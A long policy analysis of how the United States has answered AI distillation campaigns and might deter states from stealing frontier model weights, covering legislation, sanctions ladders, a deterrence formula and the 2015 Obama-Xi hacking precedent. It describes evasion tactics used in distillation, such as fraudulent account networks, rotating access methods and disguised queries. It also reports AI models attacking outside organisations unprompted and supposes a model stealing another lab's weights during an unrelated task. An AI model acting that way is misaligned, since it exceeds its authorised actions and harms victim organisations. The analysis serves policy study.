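The United States has not publicly committed to a clear response if a state steals a frontier model's weights. In 2026 it threatened Chinese companies with sanctions for distilling American models, but the steps it took were much milder than its language. The most developed proposal for a red line against stealing weights would threaten sanctions and keep most of the details secret.

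### How Washington answered distillation

American developers made the first accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, commercial go-betweens supplied the access and replaced banned accounts within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide them.

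The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that in it officials classed foreign distillation as a threat to national security and judged existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate against it. The administration vowed to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models and singled out China, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (Associated Press, 2026).

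The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The draft described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly query American models in order to copy them. The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and imposing sanctions under a 1977 law on the president's emergency economic powers. In a separate report, the House's China committee went further, asking officials to treat the practice as industrial espionage and refer cases to prosecutors.

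The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill without objection, 何 reported in late July. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A second, gentler bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on how to resist distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

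The US government made its most specific accusation in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model whose abilities surprised many people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation and warned of sanctions, and the Commerce Department looked into whether Moonshot and others had used American chips illegally. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for sanctions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*. He had a commercial as well as a political interest in them, since Moonshot had allegedly copied his company's model.

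The NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six Chinese companies in their September advisory, but an advisory imposes no penalty. China replied that distillation is common practice. It also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Diplomats often use that word for any retaliation, so China may not have meant it in the legal sense. In July, Beijing had considered limiting foreigners' access to Chinese models, a lawful step that The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* describes as possible retaliation.

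In November Hansen was still asking the government to blacklist the laboratories accused of distillation, which suggests that the government had not done so. Diplomacy is one likely reason. In July the consultant Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" a planned AI dialogue and Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping on 24 September. The meeting went ahead, and Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to talks on AI. American businesses also objected to the tougher proposals. About 200 start-ups signed a letter against banning Chinese open models, which many of them presumably use.

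The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export law did not prevent the sales, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. In June OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation.

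Nothing Washington did about distillation went beyond the lowest of the three grades, harsher but lawful penalties, and most of it fell short of that. Blacklisting an AI company would not be new, since the Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu (now Z.AI) in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Using sanctions to freeze a leading Chinese laboratory out of the American financial system would be an escalation, but the administration has so far threatened sanctions only in general terms.

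### Whether distillation is theft

China's reply is partly right. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Kratsios said that this plays a vital role in innovation when it produces smaller, more efficient models. He objected to distillation that was covert, on an industrial scale and aimed at proprietary technology. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, draws the same distinction and recommends sanctions for the fraud but not for distillation itself.

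The word "theft" is also hard to defend in law. A company that pays for Claude's answers has bought them, though training a rival model on them breaks Anthropic's terms of service. Critics of Huizenga's bill, whose concerns 何 summarises, say such terms are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and often change. They want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also worry that its public list of offenders could be based largely on accusations from American competitors of the companies listed, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each one.

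Just Security supports sanctions but describes whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets as a novel question, and suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access may fit better. It also discusses the accusation of hypocrisy, which arises because American laboratories trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

These objections make "theft" a poor label, but they do not excuse the conduct. A customer who needs thousands of false accounts knows that the seller would refuse the sale. The conduct Anthropic alleges could fairly be called fraud on a very large scale, which a government can reasonably punish without deciding whether it was theft.

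Stealing weights does not raise the same difficulty. Companies do not sell copies of their closed weights, so a thief has to break in or recruit an insider, and both are already crimes. But Huizenga's bill, despite its title, targets copying through queries, at least in the draft Bloomberg saw. Calling distillation "model theft" may also make it harder to deter the more serious act. If Washington imposed full sanctions on a company for distilling a model, it would have fewer penalties left to threaten that company with if it stole weights.

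### Measures that bear on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on AI chips that would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a Commerce Department directive. The department lifted the restrictions within weeks, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

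An export rule could not have done much about foreign hackers, who would ignore a licence requirement. It would have helped mainly against companies or employees who sent weights abroad, by giving prosecutors another charge. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of stolen weights, where the useful controls would be on the chips and cloud services that the thief needs to run the model at scale.

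Prosecutors have had some success against insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. The documents concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not a model's weights. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes a case at OpenAI, where prosecutors allege that in late September an engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI dismissed him after his arrest. In both cases the American government prosecuted individuals, as it always has with suspected spies and thieves.

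Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has written to AI companies to ask about attempts to steal their weights. He cannot force them to answer on his own, and they have reason to say little, because disclosing an intrusion worries customers and investors. But the government would need the answers before it could draw a sensible red line. If foreign services try to steal weights every week, a threat to punish each attempt would soon be impossible to carry out.

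### The proposed deterrence strategy

The fullest proposal is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a paper by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations. It recommends that the United States adopt a national AI deterrence strategy, committing it to respond to weight theft, attacks on AI infrastructure and other hostile acts against American AI. The paper names economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as responses. The aim is to deter foreign governments enough to make thefts rarer and less serious, not to stop every theft.

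The case for a declared red line starts from the gap between what Washington says about AI and what it has promised to do. In October 2024, the Biden administration adopted a policy of protecting American AI from foreign spies. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 warned against letting adversaries free-ride on American innovation. Neither specified what would happen if a foreign government stole model weights. Because private companies own the weights, a foreign intelligence service might reasonably conclude that the risk of stealing them was acceptable. If the theft then provoked a harsh American response, the United States would face the dangers of escalation without having first used the threat of that response to deter the theft.

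The strategy would combine a detailed internal policy, most of it classified, to guide the departments that would have to act together, with a short public declaration that is deliberately less specific. Gekker and colleagues want the declaration to come from the internal policy, so that officials would work out what they were prepared to do before they threatened anything. No office currently has the job of writing such a policy, and Gekker and colleagues think only senior officials could push one through.

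They suggest two tasks for outside researchers. The first is to develop principles for a graduated response, in which the severity of the American reaction would depend on the type of act. Gekker and colleagues list weight theft, sabotage, attacks through suppliers and coercion of AI staff as separate categories. The second is to examine which legal powers the government already has and how particular adversaries would interpret different threats. A think tank could do both without access to secrets, and its work would make it easier for officials to begin.

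#### How highly the experts ranked it

*AI Security Priorities* ranks the idea first in every table of results but tenth in the heading of the section on deterrence. The tables are right, since the idea has the highest score, 46.89. Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies came second, with 46.75.

The lead is too small to mean much, and it depends on the scoring method. Experts at a workshop of 14 people marked each idea from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The published average and spread for the deterrence strategy fit only one combination of marks from nine people: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2.

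(4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 9 = 46.89

On the original scale, these marks average 4.0. The same reconstruction gives intelligence sharing about 4.3, so it would have ranked higher without the conversion. The experts also disagreed more about deterrence than about any other idea in the top ten. These results support the claim that several experienced people think the strategy matters a great deal, but they don't show that the field agrees it is the first priority.

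The experts rated a more definite idea than the strategy the paper ended up recommending. The idea they rated gave the example of "committing to sanctions in response to model weight theft", whereas the written proposal, which specialists drafted separately, rejects a rigid public list of acts and matching penalties.

#### The tensions in the design

Most of the difficulties that Gekker and colleagues acknowledge arise because a threat has to be clear enough for others to believe it and flexible enough for a president to live with. If Washington promised a specific penalty for any theft of weights, it might have to impose that penalty over a minor theft or during delicate negotiations, but a vaguer threat might not impress anyone. Gekker and colleagues propose that Washington state the line clearly but keep quiet about its response options and the intelligence sources that would show who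 had crossed it.

A public declaration could also attract thieves. A government that threatens to punish anyone who steals certain files confirms that they are valuable and hints that they are vulnerable. Gekker and colleagues call this a security dilemma and say that other kinds of deterrence have faced it too. The danger is probably modest here, because foreign intelligence services already know what frontier weights are worth and the companies advertise their models' abilities. A declaration that named particular companies or models would reveal more.

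The government would also have to decide what to do when it knew who the thief was but could not prove it in public. Gekker and colleagues think that American agencies usually identify the state behind a major hack, and often the specific group, but find it harder to produce proof that others will accept. They want the strategy to settle beforehand how the United States would act on its own judgement if the accused state denied the theft. For retorsion, which includes most sanctions, the lack of public proof is a political problem more than a legal one.

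A further difficulty is that private companies' security affects how often the government would have to carry out its threat. A company that guarded its weights badly could draw the country into a confrontation with China. The proposal therefore asks for defined obligations on companies as well as government commitments to help them. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A government that accepted this responsibility would find it harder to treat a theft as a company's private loss.

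Gekker and colleagues do not say whether the United States would hold its own spies to the rule. An official who announced the red line would have to expect that question, especially if Chinese companies began to keep their best weights secret. Trump's remark about spying "like hell" on China would make it awkward to answer.

### A ladder of sanctions

Just Security's three-stage plan covers only distillation, but it is far more explicit about consequences, and officials could adapt it to weight theft.

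1. **Blacklisting.** The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and normally refuse licences for exports to them. The department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy.
2. **An emergency order.** The president would declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI. He could then forbid American cloud companies to rent the blacklisted laboratories the computing power to train models. He could also sanction individual executives and engineers, and the operators of the fraudulent accounts.
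3. **Full blocking sanctions.** If the laboratories carried on, the government would freeze their American assets and bar Americans from dealing with them, and could threaten the same against foreign cloud companies that served them.

The stages exist partly because blacklisting is easy to evade. Chinese laboratories have trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and some blacklisted technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. The stages also preserve bargaining power, because starting with blocking sanctions would invite retaliation and leave the United States with nothing more to threaten. The most serious retaliation would probably be Chinese limits on critical mineral exports, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. At each stage, Washington would say what the companies had to do to get the pressure lifted, such as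 verifiably ending their campaigns and dismantling the networks of false accounts.

That last element would be hard to apply to stolen weights. Companies can stop a distillation campaign, which goes on for months, but a theft of weights may be over in a day. Since nobody could verify a promise to delete the copy, Washington might have no condition to set for lifting sanctions except future good behaviour, and sanctions that can never be lifted are of little use in bargaining.

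The government would also have to choose a different target. Blacklisting can hurt the three laboratories because they want American chips and cloud services, but it would do almost nothing to an intelligence service that stole the weights, since such a service buys little from America. The government would have to punish the state's wider economy, or any company it caught using the stolen model. Penalties on companies would be more like the existing sanctions, but they would not punish the theft if only a military hacking unit used the model.

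### The proposals compared

| Source of the threat | Act covered | Who would face it | Threatened response | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios and Bessent, July 2026 | Covert distillation on an industrial scale | Moonshot and other Chinese companies | Possible sanctions | Vague about both the threshold and the penalty |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Improper querying to copy a model | Organisations in China and Russia | Possible blacklisting and emergency-powers sanctions | Names the tools, but critics find the act too broadly defined |
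| Just Security | Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Three named companies, then individuals and the firms that help them | Blacklisting, then restrictions on cloud services, then blocking sanctions | Very specific, with conditions for lifting the pressure |
| Gekker and colleagues | Theft of weights, sabotage and other hostile acts against American AI | Other states | Graduated measures such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties | Fairly clear about the act, deliberately vague in public about the response |

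Only Gekker and colleagues' proposal directly covers a state that steals weights, but the public would know least about its penalties. The distillation proposals specify penalties fairly clearly, but it is hard to define where ordinary use of a model ends and punishable copying begins. Copying a closed model's weights without permission is much easier to define, and a red line is more useful when nobody can plausibly claim to have crossed it by accident.

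The proposals still leave open whether a failed attempt would count. This matters because a company is more likely to catch an intruder who fails, and the loss is then small. A state might also buy a copy from criminals, or find that a contractor had taken one without orders. The victim would suffer the same loss, but a government that had promised to punish theft by states would have to decide how much state control over the thieves it needed to prove.

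The deterrence strategy also protects only American AI. A theft from a French or British company would fall outside it, though the stolen model might be just as useful for attacking American networks. Allies might join sanctions more readily if the red line covered their own companies. But a wider line would require Washington to accept risks for weights it cannot secure.

### Whether anyone proposes force

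None of these officials or authors proposes treating the theft of weights as grounds for force, or names any response that would have to be legally justified as a countermeasure. Gekker and colleagues ask for penalties severe enough to hurt, but proportionate enough to keep international support and avoid an escalating exchange. The Just Security proposal would reserve even full financial sanctions until milder steps have failed. Even Amodei, who fears that an authoritarian state could use stronger AI to gain permanent military superiority, asked in July for sanctions, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If he does not mention force, it is hardly a mainstream idea.

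But he was discussing distillation, and he might want a stronger response to the loss of the weights themselves. Governments' public silence also shows little about what they have considered in private, since Gekker and colleagues would classify most of the response plan. They want it to build on the Pentagon's existing policy for deterring cyberattacks, which allows for the use of military hackers. Nobody has yet had to react to a confirmed theft, and the senators who compared SolarWinds to an act of war did so within days of learning about it.

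## Would the threat of retaliation prevent theft?

A threat of retaliation would probably make foreign intelligence services more cautious about stealing model weights and might reduce the number of attempts. It would be unlikely to stop a determined state unless AI companies' own security was already good. The closest real test was the American threat of sanctions over Chinese commercial hacking in 2015, and people still disagree about whether it worked.

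### When a threat is enough

Punishment is one of two main ways to deter a theft. The other is denial, which discourages the thief by making the attempt likely to fail. Both affect the same calculation, because a state can compare what it expects to gain from a theft with what it expects to pay for it. Punishment deters when

a × r × C > s × V

The right-hand side is the thief's expected gain, where V is the value of the weights to the thief and s is the chance that the theft succeeds. On the left, a is the chance that the victim detects the theft and identifies the thief, r is the chance that the victim then carries out its threat, and C is the harm the retaliation would do to the thief.

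Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, s is 0.5, a is 0.6 and r is 0.3. The thief expects to gain 0.5 × 100 = 50. Its chance of punishment is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the threat works only if

C > 50 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 278

Deterring theft requires a penalty nearly three times as large as the value of the weights to the thief, because the thief expects to escape punishment more than four times out of five. A government can reduce the penalty needed by making punishment more certain, and companies can reduce it by making theft harder.

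| Change to the example | Chance of success (s) | Chance of follow-through (r) | Penalty needed (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 278 |
| The government always carries out its threat | 0.5 | 1 | 83 |
| The company improves its security | 0.1 | 0.3 | 56 |
| Both | 0.1 | 1 | 17 |

In this example, better security does more than perfect resolve, and it makes a modest threat useful. Washington might never impose a penalty of 278 on China, but it could perhaps manage 56. Spending on security can also raise the chance of catching the thief. A company that keeps its weights on a few machines, for instance, has fewer places to watch. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker studies the defender's ability to detect and attribute a cyberattack before launching one, and the defender improves that ability while strengthening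 its systems.

Deterrence depends on what the thief believes about the risk of retaliation. A government that can identify hackers very reliably gains little deterrence from that ability if nobody abroad knows about it.

### Whether failed attempts count

The condition assumes that the victim punishes an attempt whether or not the thief gets the file. If Washington punished only successful thefts, s would appear on both sides and cancel out:

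s × a × r × C > s × V, so C > V ÷ (a × r)

The penalty would then have to exceed 100 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 556, no matter how good the company's security was. It would probably have to be even higher, because a victim is less likely to notice a successful theft than a clumsy failed attempt. If victims caught and identified only three in ten successful thieves, it would have to exceed 100 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1,111.

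This is a good reason for a red line to cover failed attempts, though heavy sanctions for one would look excessive. A government could publicly name the intelligence service responsible and save sanctions for a successful theft. Even a mild penalty would help, because a thief can otherwise keep trying. With a one-in-ten chance each time, a thief has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). Security without any punishment would mostly delay theft, though a company can use the delay to learn from the attempts it catches.

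### Finding the thief

The US Navy took about 17 years to discover that John Walker was selling its cipher keys. An AI company should detect a theft sooner if the thief sends terabytes over its network, but an insider with a storage drive might avoid the network altogether. Public cases are a poor guide to the odds of detection because, according to Gekker and colleagues, publicly known attacks are only a fraction of the real number, particularly for targets as valuable as frontier AI.

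Late detection also weakens the threat of retaliation. A stolen model loses its lead over the thief's own models in roughly half a year. If the thief expects the victim to take a year to notice, it can expect to use the model for as long as it has a lead before the victim retaliates.

Once a company has noticed a theft, somebody has to work out who did it. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report on Chinese hacking by the American security company FireEye, describes investigators collecting small clues over time, such as the language settings in the hackers' software, the hours they work, the servers they use and the kinds of data they want. Investigators never find a "smoking gun". Hackers can fake these clues, but FireEye thought that even careful hackers usually make a mistake that gives them away.

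AI may make this method less reliable. A model can work at any hour and write code with comments in any language, so an intrusion it runs could leave fewer human mistakes to find. The choice of target and the servers involved would still help identify the attacker.

Even a government that is confident it knows who stole the weights may struggle to prove it in public. According to the introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that it is hard to make credible threats against limited or deniable attacks, and that covert action undermines punishment. He was writing about attacks on AI projects, but the problem should be worse for theft, because copying a file is easier to hide than sabotage.

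In 2026, American AI models attacked outside organisations without being instructed to, which raises a new difficulty for deterrence. If a Chinese company's model broke into an American laboratory and copied its weights while pursuing some other task, Beijing could truthfully deny ordering the theft, but its denial would sound the same as those it gives when it has ordered one. No threat could have deterred the decision to steal, because no official made it. A threat could at most persuade governments to keep better control of their companies' models.

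Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that deterrence needs both a credible threat against a state that misbehaves and credible restraint towards one that does not. If there were a 0.05 chance that Washington would punish China for a theft it had not committed, stealing would raise China's chance of punishment by only 0.13, to 0.18. To deter theft, the penalty would then have to exceed 50 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 385 instead of 278.

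If Beijing expects tighter chip limits and sanctions over distillation whether or not it steals weights, those measures do not deter theft. C therefore includes only the penalties that theft would add.

### Whether the victim would follow through

A thief can anticipate that the victim's government will have a weak incentive to carry out its threat after a theft. Sanctions would not recover the stolen copy, and a president dealing with a crisis may care more about the immediate costs to American exporters than about deterring the next thief.

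Deterring weight theft takes a higher chance of retaliation than deterring an attack whose gains retaliation would reverse. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies how an alliance's voting rules affect deterrence. Its adversary attacks if the chance of a response is below B ÷ (B + C), where B is the benefit of attacking and C is the cost of a response. That formula fits a response that takes away the attacker's gain as well as imposing the cost. A thief that had copied weights would keep its gain, so the threshold becomes B ÷ C. If B and C are both 50, a 50% chance of a response deters the first kind of attacker, but the weight thief would have to be certain of a response.

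The American record on sanctions against China is not encouraging. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, the legal scholars Goldsmith and Williams (2018) point out that the Treasury had been able to sanction foreign hackers since April 2015. It sanctioned hackers from Iran, North Korea and Russia. For more than three years it threatened to do the same to China over commercial hacking, but never did. When the United States charged two Chinese hackers in December 2018 over a 12-year campaign, the Trump administration considered adding sanctions, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked them to protect trade talks. The tariffs of that period were partly a response to intellectual property theft, but Trump also justified them by the trade deficit, so they were not a clear warning about hacking.

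Goldsmith and Williams add that naming the thief and then doing little can be worse than silence, because other states learn that the victim is vulnerable and unwilling to respond. By that argument, the United States may have made a later threat over weights less believable by repeatedly accusing Chinese companies of distillation in 2026 without imposing the sanctions it had threatened.

One remedy is to make punishment partly automatic. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses the "snapback" in the 2015 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, under which old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to stop them. Congress could write a similar rule for weights, with sanctions starting after an official finding of theft unless the president publicly cancelled them. That would raise r, because doing nothing would let the sanctions begin. But an automatic rule could punish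 the wrong country before anyone corrected the evidence, and the president could still cancel the sanctions. Officials might also delay the finding.

All this is harder because the victim is a private company. Its managers might hide a theft from the government, and they have reason to guard against the company's own loss but not the full damage to the country. If they expected the government to deter thieves, they might spend less on security. Gekker and colleagues therefore want public investment in security that companies could not justify commercially. Their priorities include tamper-resistant hardware to hold weights and confidential computing, which uses special areas of a processor to protect data while a program is working on it. These measures would lower s directly, whether or not a president was willing to retaliate.

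### The 2015 test

In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of China's army, the PLA, with hacking American companies. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers. That September, a week before Xi Jinping's visit, Obama said he was preparing measures to show China that the United States was not just "mildly upset", and newspapers reported that sanctions were likely.

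Morrison (2019) writes in *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum, that the reports appear to have prompted China to send a high-level delegation to Washington for four days of talks. Some analysts thought that sanctions just before the visit would have made Xi cancel it. On 25 September the two presidents pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support others who did, to give companies a competitive advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat "seemed to have worked". That is quite convincing as an explanation of the pledge, but whether the pledge reduced hacking is a separate question.

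FireEye looked at 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for it. Of these, 182 were at American organisations. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) carried a Reuters story that put the fall at 90% in two years.

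But the fall in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop as Xi's visit approached, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered the networks of four semiconductor firms, though FireEye did not see them take data.

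FireEye could also count only the intrusions it learned of through its customers and its own sensors. Hackers may go unnoticed in a network for months, so its count for spring 2016 probably missed some intrusions that were discovered later. These omissions would make the fall look steeper than it was, but they could hardly account for a drop from 70 to five.

#### What caused the fall

The case for punishment rests mainly on the 2014 charges. Wittes (2015), in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*, quotes a Washington Post report in which current and former American officials said that the PLA had begun quietly dismantling its commercial spying after the charges and had not substantially resumed it. They said it had also cracked down on officers who hacked for money on the side. China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, had carried on.

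If the officials were right, a very small penalty had a surprisingly large effect. The five officers were never likely to face trial, and Wittes admitted he did not know why the charges bothered China so much. C must have been tiny compared with the value of the commercial secrets at stake. Perhaps China took the charges as a sign that worse would follow.

Xi's own reforms could also explain the timing. Since taking power, he had been centralising the armed forces' hacking and pursuing officials who used state resources for private profit, and an army officer selling stolen designs was an obvious target. Goldsmith and Williams credit these reforms, along with the fact that hackers had learned to hide their tracks and their links to the state, and think the 2015 deal itself did little. FireEye cited the reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. Its chief executive,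 Kevin Mandia, included the threat of sanctions among the causes and told Reuters that "they all contributed", according to NDTV.

These explanations are hard to separate because the events happened within about two years of one another. More than one may also be true, since Xi could have used American complaints to justify disciplining officers he already wanted to control. In that case, the threat succeeded partly because he wanted to do what the United States demanded. A similar threat might be less effective at preventing the theft of a frontier model, which he might want much more than he wanted to protect freelance hacking.

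#### Whether it lasted

By March 2018 the US Trade Representative had concluded that China was still hacking American companies to support its industrial policy, though the office had a reason to emphasise evidence of theft because it was building a case for tariffs. Goldsmith and Williams also note that several hacks in later indictments took place after the pledge, and that by then the American government was saying Chinese commercial theft was rising sharply.

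Other official evidence was more favourable. Morrison reports that in August 2018 Michael Moss, a senior American intelligence official, said Chinese cyber activity was at "significantly lower" volumes than before the pledge. The Diplomat (2018) mentions a report from the government's counterintelligence centre which implied that the agreement might have reduced the spying it targeted. The government published no statistics that would settle the matter. The volume of hacking probably fell for several years, but commercial theft probably never stopped. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from better concealment, because officials could not count hacking they did not detect.

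Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, suggests several reasons why the agreement eroded. China may never have intended to keep it, or Xi may have regarded it as a personal deal with Obama that ended when Trump took office. The two sides also never precisely defined the line between commercial spying and spying for national security. Many technologies have both commercial and security uses, so Chinese officials could sincerely call stealing one a matter of national security. Trump's officials made this easier when they began to describe economic security as national security.

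A red line around weights would avoid that last problem if it covered any theft of them, whatever the motive. FireEye often could not tell whether stolen navigation technology would serve an army or a company, but investigators would not need to know how a state planned to use a copied model. The advantage would disappear if governments modelled the red line on the 2015 promise, which banned only theft for commercial gain, because a state could always say it had taken the model for defence.

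### Why fewer attempts may not be enough

Even the most generous account of 2015 would be limited comfort to an AI company. A 90% reduction in break-ins prevents a great deal of damage when hackers are breaking into dozens of firms, but a thief needs only one good copy of a model.

Suppose foreign services made 50 separate attempts to steal a company's weights in a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. At least one would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%). If the threat of retaliation cut the number of attempts to five, the chance of at least one success would still be 41%, or 97% if weaker security gave each attempt an even chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the thieves do not improve. Some apparently did improve after 2014, and five patient attempts may be more likely to succeed than 50 careless ones. A threat could therefore reduce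 the number of break-ins that companies notice without much reducing the number of thefts.

### Moving around the line

A thief deterred from stealing weights can still distil the model, recruit an engineer or steal training methods. A threat that covered only weights might lead thieves to put more effort into these alternatives.

In 2015, Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack* similarly predicted that at best China would hack American companies less and pursue the same goals through human sources and by buying companies. There is also some evidence that hackers switched to targets in other countries. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* quotes Costin Raiu of the Russian security firm Kaspersky, who said that Chinese-speaking groups sharply reduced their theft from American and British organisations after the pledge. Within two months, Kaspersky saw a 300% increase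 in their attacks on Russian targets. FireEye mentions a group that apparently stopped attacking American organisations and was then seen attacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. Neither account proves that the pledge caused the change, but a red line that protected only American models could similarly send thieves to a French or British laboratory.

Substitutes for theft make the threat easier to enforce but less valuable. Suppose that distillation and recruitment would give the thief 40 of the 100 units of value. A successful theft would then add only 60, the expected gain would fall to 30, and the penalty would have to exceed 30 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 167, rather than 278, to deter the theft. But deterring it would also spare the victim a smaller loss, because its rival would still get the 40.

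Mueller's third strategy, after denial and punishment, is to make good behaviour more rewarding. Selling foreign customers lawful access to a model would give states that mainly want to use it a reason not to steal it, and the threat of losing that access would be an extra penalty for theft. Selling access would help much less with China, because access also makes distillation possible. It would not satisfy a state that wanted the model without its safeguards either.

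### Which states a threat would stop

A threat would probably work best against a state that traded heavily with the United States, had no strong AI laboratory and could buy access to a good model. Such a state would have a lot to lose and little need to steal, but Washington also has less reason to worry about it.

Russia, Iran and North Korea already face extensive American sanctions, and more would do them comparatively little harm. China has much more to lose, but the threat is least believable against it because its economic importance allows it to retaliate. This is partly why Washington has hesitated to punish it.

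A threat of retaliation would more likely change how China's services stole than persuade them to give up. They might avoid attempts that were likely to be detected, use contractors whose links to the state were harder to prove, or wait until an important summit had passed. A delay of a few months is worth more for weights than for most secrets, because a model loses much of its value to a thief once its successor arrives. But the services could wait and steal the successor instead, so the threat would have to work again.

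Threats also stop the less valuable thefts first. An intelligence service taking fewer risks will keep its best people for the model it most wants, perhaps an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. If such a model were worth 1,000 to the thief instead of 100, the penalty in the starting example would have to exceed 2,778 to deter the theft. If the government's resolve did not change, the company would have to cut the thief's chance of success from one in two to one in a hundred to bring the required penalty back down to 56.

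## Would retaliation, or the threat of it, raise the risk of war?

Indictments or sanctions in response to a theft of weights would hardly raise the risk of war, but an attack on the data centre holding the stolen weights could start one. The danger would be greatest just after a theft, if the victim's leaders believed that the model was decisive and that force could still destroy the only stolen copy. Research on cyber conflict gives good reason to expect restraint, but it mostly concerns incidents that no government thought decisive.

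### What each response could undo

Indictments and sanctions are the mildest responses, and neither removes the stolen copy. The other side usually responds in kind. When Washington tightened its chip limits in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month. Sanctions over stolen weights could set off a similar exchange, which would be expensive but would give neither side a military reason to move first.

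The next step up is a cyber operation to delete or corrupt the stolen copy. To delete it, American hackers would have to find every duplicate, and they could not reach one on a disconnected drive. They could instead quietly alter some of the weights so that the model gave worse answers. But the thief's engineers could compute a digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if any part of the file does, when the file arrived. A later check would then expose the tampering, and they would restore the model from a backup.

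China would probably answer such an operation with hacking of its own, or say nothing. The larger risk is that it would misread the intrusion. A Chinese officer who found American hackers inside a military data centre could not easily tell whether they meant to erase one file or disable the centre before a war.

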